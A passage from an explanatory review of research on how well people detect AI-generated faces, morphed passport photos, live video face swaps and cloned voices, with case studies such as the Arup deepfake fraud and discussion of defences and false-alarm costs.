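| Rehman and colleagues: face regions and glitches | A diffusion model | 93% of fakes caught | 95% of fakes caught |

Nearly all the evidence that training helps comes from StyleGAN faces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it also tested faces from a diffusion model. Halfway through the experiment, 95 people learned to inspect the face region by region, starting with the ears, and to look for flaws such as incomplete glasses, while another 89 took a coffee break instead. The training greatly improved detection of the GAN faces. It made no significant difference to detection of the diffusion faces, but people caught about nine in ten of those anyway, so there was little room for improvement. Each half of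 the experiment included only four faces from each generator.

So nobody has shown that training on StyleGAN faces helps people spot convincing pictures from newer tools. Dawel says her team still has to find out whether its training works for other generators. Overall impressions may well remain useful clues for longer than glitches, since any generator that learns from many photographs could tend to produce average-looking faces. But a fraudster could select a generated face with a crooked nose, and participants in Sulimani and colleagues' experiment remembered generated faces better than real ones. Someone who had learned that forgettable faces are fake might do badly on such distinctive or memorable faces.

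The six impressions are probably also less useful for detecting impersonation. A good forgery of a real person has to reproduce that person's asymmetries and distinctive features, which would make the face less average. Dawel and colleagues trained people on StyleGAN faces, which don't depict any particular person, so their results don't show whether the impressions help against impersonation.

Some evidence suggests that the benefit of training lasts for a few weeks. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments, with 661 people in total, on training that combined advice about which features to look for with practice on examples. Untrained people did worse than chance on StyleGAN2 faces, while trained people did better than chance and still did so after 20 days. An employer could repeat a short course every few weeks, although it would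 have to update the examples as generators changed. Gray and colleagues did not retest their participants, and Dawel's team is still working on making the benefits last.

Training can also make people suspicious of genuine pictures. In the experiment by Rehman and colleagues, trained participants caught 79% of all fakes but recognised only 63% of real photographs, compared with 58% and 78% in the control group. Overall accuracy was 71% with training and 68% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Trained participants were only slightly better at distinguishing fakes from real photographs (d′ of about 1.15 against 1.0), so most of the apparent improvement in catching fakes came from a greater readiness to say "fake".

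Suppose a bank receives 10,000 selfies, of which 100 are generated. At these rates, untrained staff would catch 58 of the fakes and doubt about 2,140 genuine customers. Trained staff would catch 79 and doubt about 3,650. For each additional fake caught, the bank would investigate about 70 more genuine customers. In practice, staff might be less suspicious because fakes are rare, as can happen when impostors are rare.

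Dolan points out that the features of generated faces overlap with those of exceptionally attractive or symmetrical real people. Staff who learn to distrust regular features may therefore keep stopping these customers more often than others, and the customers can respond only by sending another photograph that shows the same features.

Earlier visual training improved people's detection of fakes without helping them recognise real images, but it may be possible to design training that does both. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute session for intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. An expert pointed out patterns in 50 generated images and seven real ones, and the analysts became better at telling the two apart. The pictures included whole scenes and complicated poses, which give a generator more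 opportunities to make mistakes than a plain portrait does. A selfie for a bank shows little except a face, so the analysts' improvement may not carry over to it.

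## Morphed photos that match two people

A morph is a single photo that blends two people's faces and resembles both. People who know them both can usually recognise each of them in it. A passport officer normally knows neither, so the morph just looks like a stranger. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a NIST guide, includes a morph of two familiar people beside a morph of two unfamiliar people. The second is much harder to recognise as a blend.

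If a morph gets into a passport, two people can travel on it, and the usual checks are unlikely to stop either of them. The watermarks and inks are genuine because a passport office issued the document. The traveller is a live person whose face resembles the photo. Half of the picture comes from the traveller and half from somebody else, so an officer who looks for similarities will find real ones, and "Is this the same person?" has no clear yes-or-no answer. It would be more useful to ask whether the photo ever showed a single person, but officers have little reason to question the photo's authenticity when the passport is obviously genuine.

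### How a morph gets into a genuine passport

Passport applications are the weak point, because many countries let applicants supply their own photo. *Face morphing attacks* describes a typical fraud. Someone with a clean record applies for a passport with a morph of himself and a second man, whose criminal record prevents him from travelling. The passport office compares the morph with earlier photos of the applicant, sees a resemblance and issues the passport. The applicant then gives it to the second man, who also resembles the photo.

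Nobody knows how often people use morphed photos. Ngan and Grother report that the known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration work. They cite cases from Slovenia and a 2018 stunt in which the activist group Peng got a photomontage into a passport.

An impostor is much more likely to pass with a morphed passport photo than with the passport of someone who looks similar. *Face morphing attacks* tested this on a campus, where student volunteers showed strangers a small photo and asked whether it showed the volunteer. Strangers accepted a morph of the volunteer and a similar-looking person 49% of the time, but accepted a photo of the similar-looking person only 16% of the time. When the volunteers asked for any reason not to accept the morph as an ID photo, only 15 of the 470 strangers who saw one mentioned editing or something similar.

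Some volunteers never got their morph accepted, while others always did. In 18 of the 19 pairs where both people presented the same morph, it worked better for one person than for the other. This is an obstacle to the fraud, because the photo has to pass as the applicant at the passport office and as the traveller at the border.

### One photo or two

A checker may have to judge a suspected morph by itself or beside a photo known to be genuine. Passport staff handling a first application often have only the applicant's photo, so they have to look for signs of editing. At a border, an officer or an automated gate can also compare the passport photo with a new picture of the traveller. Ngan and Grother suggest checking the ears and looking for scars and moles that appear in only one of the pictures.

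The largest test of professionals, *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022), covered both situations. Its participants were border guards, passport staff and other specialists, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries. The researchers made morphs from pairs of people of similar age, sex, ethnicity and skin colour, and two specialists retouched many of them to remove visible flaws. Participants worked online with no time limit, and could zoom in and take breaks.

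A group of 469 professionals averaged 64.1% correct over 400 pairs, each with a trusted photo for comparison. On 180 single photos, 410 of them averaged 59.0%. A group of 103 students took only the paired test.

| Occupation | With a trusted photo | Single photo |
|---|---|---|
| Face-comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, central units | 65.7% | 61.5% |
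| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Passport and visa case handlers | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts at embassies, police districts and ID offices | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 56.9% | Not tested |

These scores look slightly better than guessing, but they are hard to interpret because most of the pictures were morphs. In the single-photo test, 120 of the 180 pictures were morphs, so answering "morph" every time would have scored 67%, more than the average professional. The error rates are more informative. They imply, by a rough calculation, that the professionals caught about 65% of the morphs but also called about 53% of the genuine photos morphs, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3.

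The mix was even more uneven in the paired test. According to the researchers' list of trials, 384 of the 400 pairs included a morph and only 16 did not, so the 64.1% average mostly reflects how many morphs people caught. People also wrongly flagged about 37% of the genuine pairs, and the two rates together give a d′ of about 0.7. A trusted photo seems to have helped more than the five-point difference in average scores suggests, although the two tests used different faces.

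In the paired test, neither length of training in comparing faces nor training in document examination made a significant difference. People with no training in comparing faces scored 62.8%, and those with more than five years of it scored 62.5%. The 44 face-comparison experts still did significantly better than the other professionals. Twelve of them scored above 90%, but at least one scored below 24%, so the job title is a poor predictor of an individual's score. As with ordinary face matching, it is unclear how much of the experts' advantage comes from talent.

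Participants improved during the paired test, from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last. Godage and colleagues take this as a sign that training with many examples would help. It might, but nearly all the pairs contained a morph, and participants saw their score after every hundred pairs. They could have raised their scores just by answering "morph" more often. The researchers found no clear improvement in the single-photo test, where answering "morph" more often would have helped much less.

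Godage and colleagues conclude that software did better than people, but not every program did. The best one, which compared two photos, was about 98% accurate on digital images, missing no morphs and flagging 4% of genuine photos. The other program that compared two photos called every picture a morph, so it was right 50% of the time. Of the two programs that judged single photos, one was right between 60% and 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had processed the pictures. The other caught 97% of the unretouched digital morphs but also flagged 77% of the genuine photos, so it was hardly more useful than the professionals.

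### Why training worked in some experiments and failed in others

Earlier experiments had suggested that people could learn to spot morphs quite easily. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked 28 people to act as passport officers and decide whether a face matched a passport photo. Nobody told them that some of the photos were morphs. They accepted 68% of the morphs that blended two faces equally, compared with 8% of photos of a different person.

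The researchers then warned another 42 people about morphs, showed them examples and told them to look for flaws such as "the ghost outline of another face". These participants could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch", and they accepted only 21% of the even blends. The share of even blends that each person identified as morphs ranged from 14% to 100%. People who were good at rejecting photos of different people also tended to be good at spotting morphs, but skill at accepting genuine matches was unrelated to spotting them.

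*Detecting morphed passport photos* (Robertson, Mungall and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could spot morphs without a second photo for comparison. Eighty visitors to a public event looked at sets of ten photos, half of them morphs, and picked out the ones they thought were manipulated. They caught just under half of the morphs. All of them then read brief advice on what to look for, and half also practised on 20 pairs of photos with feedback. Detection rose to 71% with advice alone and 79% with practice as well. The share of genuine photos wrongly flagged as morphs fell from about a quarter to 7%, so people had become better at telling the two apart and weren't just more suspicious.

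*Face morphing attacks* repeated this experiment in 2019 with better morphs, and the benefit disappeared. The two groups, 80 people in total, scored 56% and 52%, and neither improved. When asked during practice which of two photos was the morph, they were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 89% in the 2018 experiment.

Picture quality probably explains most of this conflict. Both teams used the same blending software, but the 2018 morphs still had obvious flaws, such as a second outline around the hair, and the 2018 advice told people to look for them. The 2019 researchers had retouched their morphs to remove these flaws, so they advised people to look for unusually smooth skin and irregular hair instead. In a further experiment, 20 people who read this advice before judging single photos scored 57%, while 20 who did not read it scored 54%, but the difference was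 not significant. Those who had read it flagged 59% of the morphs and 45% of the genuine photos.

So the early training did work, but it taught people to spot careless editing. A passport office might still want to offer it, since some applicants will submit careless morphs and the lesson takes only a few minutes. But it shouldn't expect staff to catch a fraudster who edits more carefully.

The live test in *Face morphing attacks* is slightly more encouraging. After the strangers said whether the photo showed the volunteer, they read the advice and said whether they thought it was a morph. They flagged 64% of the morphs and 36% of the genuine photos, a d′ of 0.73, about as good as the professionals' result with a trusted photo. The researchers suggest that talking to the volunteer gave the strangers more information about the face. Uneven lighting may also have made these morphs easier to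 spot.

Two other studies that Godage and colleagues describe also had different results. In one from 2021, people detected 58.3% of morphs without training and 59.2% with it. In the other, 14 people who were extremely familiar with morphs, including ID specialists in border control, correctly judged 97% of single photos, while 42 inexperienced people correctly judged 79%. Five-sixths of those photos were morphs, so answering "morph" every time would have scored 83%, still well below 97%. Long experience with morphs in particular may therefore help when a five-minute lesson does not, though 14 people are too few to settle it.

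### Super-recognisers and manipulated passport photos

Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*, found that super-recognisers are better than other people at spotting morphs. This was not obvious in advance, since spotting a morph doesn't require recognising anyone. Busch, Davis and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Does the ‘super recogniser’ advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*. In each of two tests, 89 super-recognisers and 92 people of ordinary ability saw 60 pairs of photos for 15 seconds each. One photo in each pair was a trusted image, and participants had to decide whether the other had been manipulated. Half of the suspect photos were manipulated in one test and a quarter in the other.

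Super-recognisers did significantly better on both tests, and not because they took longer to answer. Christoph Busch, one of the researchers, told Norwegian SciTech News that they were better at recognising genuine photos as well as morphs. Greater suspicion alone would not make them better at both.

In the first test, 15 of the 30 manipulated photos were morphs, ten showed retouched faces and five showed swapped faces. In the second, seven of the 15 manipulated photos were morphs. A passport office therefore can't work out from super-recognisers' overall advantage exactly how many more morphs they would catch. Scores on face tests, people's ratings of their own ability and their response times together explained just over 20% of the variation in how well people detected manipulation.

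Selecting people who are good at spotting morphs also has a limit. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate, who worked on this study and the large test of professionals, told Norwegian SciTech News that really good morphs are almost impossible for people or current software to detect. She sees super-recognisers mainly as mentors who could help the police design better training for everyone else.

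### Newer morphs and detection software

AI models can now generate a morph instead of blending two photographs. For years these were worse than blends at fooling face recognition software, but *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest ones are about as effective and sometimes more so. At a workshop in May 2026, the researcher Kiran Raja described morphs from diffusion models as the hardest to detect, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Blending tends to leave flaws around features such as the eyes and nostrils, which diffusion models can avoid. The large test of professionals dates from 2022 and used blended photographs, so professionals may well do worse on the morphs of 2026 than its results suggest.

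Software has the same difficulty with unfamiliar morphs when it checks only one photo. Ngan and Grother report that single-photo detectors can work well on morphs from a program they were trained on, but often do very poorly on morphs from other programs. Detectors that compare two photos are more consistent, because they rely on differences in identity between the faces rather than traces of editing. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* puts their accuracy between 72% and 90%.

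Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that in May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading paired detector that would catch roughly 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photo in a hundred. That is a d′ of about 2.9, compared with about 0.7 for the professionals in the 2022 test when they had a trusted photo. If the professionals had also flagged only one genuine photo in a hundred, they would have caught about 5% of the morphs. The comparison is rough because the pictures were different, but the gap is very large.

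Even this detector would raise mostly false alarms. If a passport office received 100,000 renewals and ten of the photos were morphs, the detector would catch about seven and flag about 1,000 genuine photos. An office could perhaps investigate 1,000 photos, but staff with the error rates of the 2022 professionals would flag about 37,000. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

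Ngan's results show that the leading face recognition programs make far fewer errors on ordinary photos than they did seven years ago, but are hardly any better at rejecting morphs. A program that tolerates ageing and poor lighting has to accept a photo that is only fairly similar to the traveller, and a morph is fairly similar to both of the people it was made from.

Face recognition may be more useful for searching a passport office's own records. When somebody applies with a morphed photo, the search may return a second person who also resembles it. Ngan and Grother consider this particularly promising for renewals, and many passport offices already have the software. The search can find the second person only if that person's photo is in the database. Even if it isn't, the morph may match the applicant's own earlier photos weakly enough to raise suspicion.

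### Taking the photo under supervision

A passport office can avoid most of this problem by taking the photo itself, since applicants then have no chance to submit a morph that someone would have to detect. Ngan and Grother consider keeping morphs out of the system one of the most effective defences, and recommend having a trusted attendant present when the photo is taken.

Busch told Norwegian SciTech News that Norway does not let passport applicants provide their own photos, but that many other European countries do. Biometric Update describes Germany as taking a global lead in keeping manipulated images out of identity documents. The problem extends beyond passports. Godage and colleagues cite a US visa application that asks for an uploaded photo. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks* want other identity documents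 to have the same protection as passports, because a fraudster can use a less secure document to obtain a more secure one.

The main objection is that some applicants would have to travel a long way to an office. Governments can reduce this problem by authorising trained photographers in town halls or post offices to take the pictures and send them directly to the passport office. They can also use photo booths or secure phone apps that transmit the picture without letting the applicant handle it. Ngan and Grother trust these unattended methods less, because an applicant could, for example, hold up a tablet showing a morph in front of a booth's camera. A booth or app therefore needs a reliable liveness check, which a human attendant provides by watching.

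Supervision also doesn't affect photos already in circulation. If a country issues the same number of ten-year passports every year and starts supervising all photos today, half of its valid passports will still have unsupervised photos in five years. Someone who obtained a morphed passport the day before the change could use it for almost ten more years. A government could shorten this period by recalling old passports, but that would be expensive and inconvenience millions of honest holders.

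Border officers also have to accept passports from countries that still let applicants send in their own photos. Ngan and Grother suggest that automated gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries with supervised photos, which would spare those travellers some false alarms. The gates would also have to check the date of issue, because passports issued before a country began supervising photos could still contain morphs. For these older passports, a border agency could compare fingerprints where the passport contains them. Officials usually collect fingerprints in person, so the second traveller's would not match the applicant's even if the photo matched both people.

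A supervised photo shows a real person, but that person may be an impostor. A man could pose as a friend who looks like him and apply in person to renew the friend's passport. The official would take a genuine photo of him, and someone would still have to notice that it didn't match the friend's earlier photos.

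## Swapped faces on live video

A passport office can insist on meeting its applicants, but many banks, employers and colleagues see the other person only on a video call. A bank agent compares the face on the screen with a driving licence. A recruiter may have only a photograph on a CV to compare it with, unless the company asks for an identity document. A colleague compares it with a remembered face, so this is one of the few identity checks in which the checker already knows what the person looks like.

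A live face swap lets a fraudster appear on such a call with somebody else's face. Software finds the fraudster's face in each video frame, works out its angle and expression, generates the victim's face to match, and blends it into the picture. It does this many times a second, so the victim's face seems to turn, blink and laugh whenever the fraudster does. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that a single public photo of the victim can be enough for a swap.

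A live swap can therefore pass both matching and a simple liveness check. The agent then has to judge whether the video is authentic, and nearly all the evidence on how well people do this comes from recorded clips.

### Judging recorded clips

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, when guessing would give 50%. However, all of these studies used still faces. For video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 papers that found people performed close to chance.

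In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies and found that people's accuracy varied widely, as did the ways researchers measured it. Movement may help people spot fakes. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a study in which people did no better than chance on still images but outperformed detection software on short videos.

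In several experiments from 2026, people told real videos from manipulated ones at rates well above chance. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognised 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people decided whether the speaker in a clip was the person named, a task closer to an identity check. They accepted about 27% of the manipulated clips and 88% of the genuine ones.

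Shykula and colleagues had the same people judge different kinds of fake. The participants, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions of 30 silent five-second clips each. Half the clips were fake. Some fakes came from recent AI models that generate the whole scene, and the rest from two existing collections, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak, which include face swaps. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the average rates.

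| Recorded clips | Fakes caught | Real videos accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, whole scene generated | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.8 |
| Shykula and colleagues, Celeb-DF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.3 |
| Shykula and colleagues, DeepSpeak | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.1 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% | 1.4 |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | 73% | 88% | 1.8 |

Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as barely above chance, which is a little unfair to the participants. They called only 24% of the real videos fake, so if they had been unable to tell real from fake, they would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. They caught about that share, 25%, of the fakes from one model, which started each clip from the first frame of a real video.

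Face swaps matter more for live calls than fully generated scenes do. The 74.5% detection rate for Celeb-DF++ overstates how well people spot face swaps, because that collection also contains animated photographs, which people mostly found easier to spot. By a rough calculation, people detected about 59% of the fakes made with its eight face-swapping methods. The rate ranged from 42% to 80% between methods, though each method had fewer than 90 answers. Someone who has learned to spot one kind of swap may therefore miss another.

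People also overestimate their accuracy. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged clips from two older collections, and their confidence was about 12 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On one collection, their accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% when they judged the same clips again in a procedure that included feedback, but they may have remembered some of the answers. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, participants were less accurate on deepfakes than on real videos but just as confident.

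Super-recognisers are somewhat better than other people at spotting generated photos and morphs, but *Deepfake Detection in Super-Recognizers and Police Officers* (Ramon, Vowels and Groh, 2024) found that they were not significantly better at spotting deepfake videos in either of two experiments. In one, 193 people, including 106 super-recognisers, saw pairs of videos and picked the deepfake. In the other, 132 people, including 68 super-recognisers, judged one video at a time. Among the Berlin police officers who took part, scores on the force's own face tests were almost unrelated to deepfake detection, with rank correlations of 0.12 and −0.03.

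Super-recognisers may still have a small advantage. They did better on single videos, and the difference would have met the usual threshold for significance, but the researchers had set a much stricter one because they were making many comparisons. They suggest that movement may have helped everyone enough to even out the groups' scores. The deepfakes came from a collection published in 2020, and newer ones might give a different result. For now, a bank has no good reason to expect that staff chosen for their skill at matching faces will also be good at spotting swapped faces on video.

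### From clips to conversations

It is unclear whether a fake is easier to spot on a live call than in a recorded clip. Live fakes should contain more mistakes because the software has only a fraction of a second to make each frame, while the freely available models that Shykula and colleagues used took between 3 and 33 minutes on a powerful chip to make each clip. But participants in that experiment knew that some clips were fake and could watch each one up to ten times. A bank agent sees each moment once, in a compressed picture, while asking questions and filling in a form.

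For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paid 200 people to spend at least ten minutes on a video call with a "study representative", who in some cases conducted a mock job interview. The representative was an AI system with a generated face and voice, but the researchers did not reveal this until afterwards. When they asked participants how long it had taken them to realise, 80.5% said less than ten seconds and 1% said they had never realised.

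These answers probably overstate how well people would do against an impostor. People who have just learned that they were talking to an AI may easily believe that they knew all along. One participant chose "over 5 minutes" but wrote that the mouth movements had given it away from the beginning. The study also had no comparison group that talked to a real person, so we don't know how many people would have mistaken a human for an AI.

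The AI systems also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation. A face swap does not have this weakness, because the person behind it can talk normally. The faces in the experiment were also stock characters, so nobody had to compare them with a document or a memory.

None of these experiments measured how often a bank agent, a recruiter or a colleague accepts a swapped face on a live call. Even a good estimate of that rate would not show how much fraud the check prevents. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that spotting a fake helps only if it happens in time and changes what the person does next. They propose testing whole scenarios, in which a caller asks for something and the other person decides whether to comply. Researchers would count how many attacks failed and how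 many honest calls went ahead without unnecessary interruption.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to fraudsters. Most public information about the case comes from the Hong Kong police.

The fraud began in the middle of the month with a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. According to the South China Morning Post, it said the employee had to carry out a secret transaction. HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that he suspected phishing.

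He then joined a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other staff. They looked and sounded like people he recognised, and he dismissed his doubts. A police officer, Baron Chan, later told reporters that everyone the man saw was fake, according to Gangcuangco in *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*.

On the call, the employee was told to send the money to five local bank accounts, and he made 15 transfers. Business Insider reports that he realised it was a scam after about a week, when he contacted headquarters. The money had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

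The employee's first judgement was right, but the video call changed his mind. He seems to have treated the call as a check on the message, although the same people were behind both. Seeing several colleagues treat the request as normal probably made the call more convincing, because they seemed like separate witnesses. Knowing their faces may not have protected him much, since familiarity with a celebrity did not help people spot generated pictures in experiments by Kramer and colleagues.

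Before making the first of the 15 transfers, the employee could have checked the request by calling the chief financial officer or headquarters, using contact details that did not come from the message. He did not, and the demand for secrecy gave him a reason not to ask anyone. He discovered the fraud when he later contacted headquarters.

US prosecutors describe a similar use of secrecy in an indictment announced in November 2026. They allege that a group used AI to mimic chief executives and took about $129 million. The defendants are presumed innocent. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an investment bank employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, with a nondisclosure agreement attached and the name of an outside lawyer to call.

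The Arup case is limited evidence about live face swaps because the fakes may have been prepared in advance. Police said the fraudsters made them from publicly available video and audio, which is consistent with either method. An unexpected question might have exposed prepared footage, but a fraudster using a live swap could have answered it. A call to headquarters would have exposed the fraud in either case.

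### False applicants in job interviews

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), part of the FBI, warned employers in June 2022 about people who used deepfakes and stolen personal details to apply for remote jobs. IC3's *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions* lists jobs in programming, databases and other information technology, some of which gave access to customers' personal data or company finances. In some interviews, the applicant's lip movements did not quite match the speech, and in others the sound of a cough or sneeze did not match the video. People whose identities had been stolen also complained, and background checks turned up stolen details.

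This is official evidence that such interviews happen, but it does not show how common they are. It also likely overrepresents clumsy attempts, because employers who noticed nothing would not have complained. Some of the complaints may not have involved a swapped face. IC3 refers to "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes", and a mismatch between lips and speech could also come from a poor connection or an applicant miming to somebody else's voice.

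Unlike a bank agent, a recruiter may have no photograph of the applicant to compare with the face on the video, in which case any believable face will do. But employers usually have more time than banks, and they can ask to meet the applicant before giving them access to company systems. Ho and colleagues describe a 2026 case in Japan in which a suspected deepfake applicant withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person. Later checks linked the identity on the application to a real executive.

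Meeting in person prevents an applicant from using a swapped face, but the employer still has to compare the applicant with an identity document, and people make many mistakes when they do this. Genuine applicants also have to travel, which can be a serious obstacle if they live in another country. An employer could reduce the amount of travel by asking only the person it intends to hire to come in.

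### Turning the head and covering the face

Common advice for people who suspect a deepfake is to ask the caller to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of the face, and to look for flicker. This advice had a sound basis a few years ago. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed a test for callers modelled on the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The caller would have to do something easy for a person but difficult for live deepfake software, such as turning the head to an oblique angle, holding a hand in front of the face or standing up.

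These movements are difficult for face-swapping software because it has to keep finding and redrawing the face. In profile, much of the face is out of sight. When a hand passes in front, the software has to work out which parts of the picture are hand and which are face, or it may draw the victim's cheek over the fingers. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) reports an early trial in which a live fake looked realistic, with negligible distortion, as long as the face stayed turned toward the camera.

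Firc and colleagues tested such challenges against two current face-swapping tools. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 with a swapped face. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then performed a random series of actions. Detection software, not a person, judged the video.

The researchers measured how often the software gave a swapped session a higher suspicion score than a genuine one. If the software were guessing, it would do this half the time. It did so 88% of the time when the volunteers sat still, and 99% when the researchers averaged the scores over all the actions. Asking the caller to move seems to help, although some of the gain may have come from having more than two seconds of video to judge.

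The evidence about particular movements is much weaker. Turning or leaning the head, alone or combined with another action, gave some of the best results, but with only six volunteers the improvement could be due to chance. Changing expression gave no clear benefit. Covering part of the face made detection worse for one of the tools, which scored 84%, compared with 91% for sitting still. The researchers call this result exploratory, but it is a good reason not to rely on the hand test.

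A person on a call might also miss what the software detects. Shykula and colleagues found that the generator whose clips fooled people most often was one of the easier ones for software to detect. Firc and colleagues did not test whether a bank agent watching the same head turn would notice anything wrong.

Flicker is also becoming less useful as a sign of a swapped face. Older software often treated each frame almost separately, so the face could change slightly between frames. Ho and colleagues report that newer systems take neighbouring frames into account and have largely removed the flicker. Some can also imitate natural blinking. A smooth picture is therefore weak evidence that the caller is genuine, and a checker who takes it as proof may become more confident in a fake.

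### When a genuine caller fails

A poor connection can produce many of the same signs as a face swap. Compression blurs the edge of a moving hand, lost frames make the picture jump, and delays separate the lips from the speech. In the experiment by Firc and colleagues, the software typically took about a second longer to confirm that a volunteer had performed the requested action when the face was swapped. A busy home network could easily delay a genuine caller by that much.

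Their full system refused four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%) and missed about 3% of the swapped ones. With so few genuine sessions, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Genuine customers at home might well fail more often, because the volunteers sat in daylight in front of a good camera and the researchers left out sessions that ran out of time.

Suppose a bank checks 1,000 people by video, and ten of them are using face swaps. At these rates, the system would stop nearly all of the ten but also refuse about 110 genuine customers. People judging by eye might miss more swaps and refuse more genuine customers. Participants in Shykula and colleagues' experiment called about a quarter of real clips fake, although they expected more fakes than a bank agent would.

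A genuine caller can't do much about a failed test. If the connection blurs the hand the first time, it will probably do so again. A bank that treats the blur as proof of fraud will keep refusing the same customers, particularly those with old phones or slow connections. An injury or disability may also prevent some callers from turning their heads far or raising a hand.

A failed test is more useful as a reason to check another way, such as through a branch visit or a call to a number the bank already has, than as a reason to block the account. The extra check delays genuine customers, but that is much better for them than losing access because of a bad connection.

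## Recognising a voice, and cloned voices

On the telephone, a checker can recognise a caller only by voice. A help-desk worker has often never met the employee a caller claims to be, and has no recording for comparison. A bank may have recordings of earlier calls, and a colleague or relative remembers the person's voice. It helps to know how well people tell genuine voices apart before asking how any of these checkers would cope with a cloned one.

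### Matching a stranger's voice

*Familiarity Is Key* describes a voice-matching test similar to the Glasgow test for faces. Listeners hear 40 pairs of sentences, each lasting four to five seconds, and decide whether the same person spoke both. In half the pairs one person speaks both sentences, and in the rest the researchers paired speakers who sounded alike. Everyone in the recordings had a standard southern British accent, so accent did little to help listeners tell them apart.

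People are not very good at such tasks. In *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, listeners who did not know the speakers were right about 68.8% of pairs. That is close to the average for faces on the Kent test and well below the average on the easier Glasgow test. The listeners rejected 80.6% of pairs from different speakers but accepted only 57.0% of pairs from the same speaker, a d′ of about 1.0. Their main mistake was hearing one person as two, much like the British students who sorted photographs of the Dutch celebrities. A bank that relied on these judgements would refuse more than two in five genuine customers.

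*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners answered "same speaker" 91% of the time when two clips came from the same recording, 69% when they came from different recordings of one speaker, and 26% when they came from two different speakers of the same sex, age group and accent group. The drop from 91% to 69% presumably reflects differences between recordings, such as the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood. A bank agent who compares this morning's call with a sample from last year has the same difficulty.

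Strong emotion makes matching even harder. In *Familiarity and task context*, listeners who did not know the speakers judged about 59.6% of pairs correctly when the speech was highly expressive, and their d′ fell to about 0.5. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* that people recognise voices better in their native language, because they can use small differences in pronunciation.

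A help-desk worker who spoke to the real employee last month has to compare the caller's voice with a memory. *A sound effect* describes an experiment by Sørensen in which listeners tried to pick out a stranger's voice from a line-up after a delay. They succeeded 74% of the time when the voice was unusually high or low, but only 56% of the time when its pitch was typical.

Recognising a speaker and detecting a cloned voice are probably both harder over the telephone. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, which removes some of the detail that distinguishes one speaker from another. Tang and Groh took their genuine recordings from interviews and podcasts, which generally sound better than a phone call.

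### Voices people know

Familiarity helps with voices, as it does with faces. In *Familiarity and task context*, listeners who knew the speakers judged 81.2% of pairs correctly. They were better than listeners who didn't know the speakers both at recognising when a pair came from the same person (72.5% correct) and when it came from two different people (89.9%). In *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, people who knew the three speakers were also better at grouping each speaker's clips together and at keeping different speakers' clips apart.

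But familiar voices seem to be harder to recognise than familiar faces. Nearly all the Dutch volunteers who knew the two celebrities sorted every photograph correctly, while listeners who knew the speakers still misjudged almost one pair in five. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Still, people have less reason to be confident that they have recognised their boss on the phone than in person.

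### Does a clone sound like the right person?

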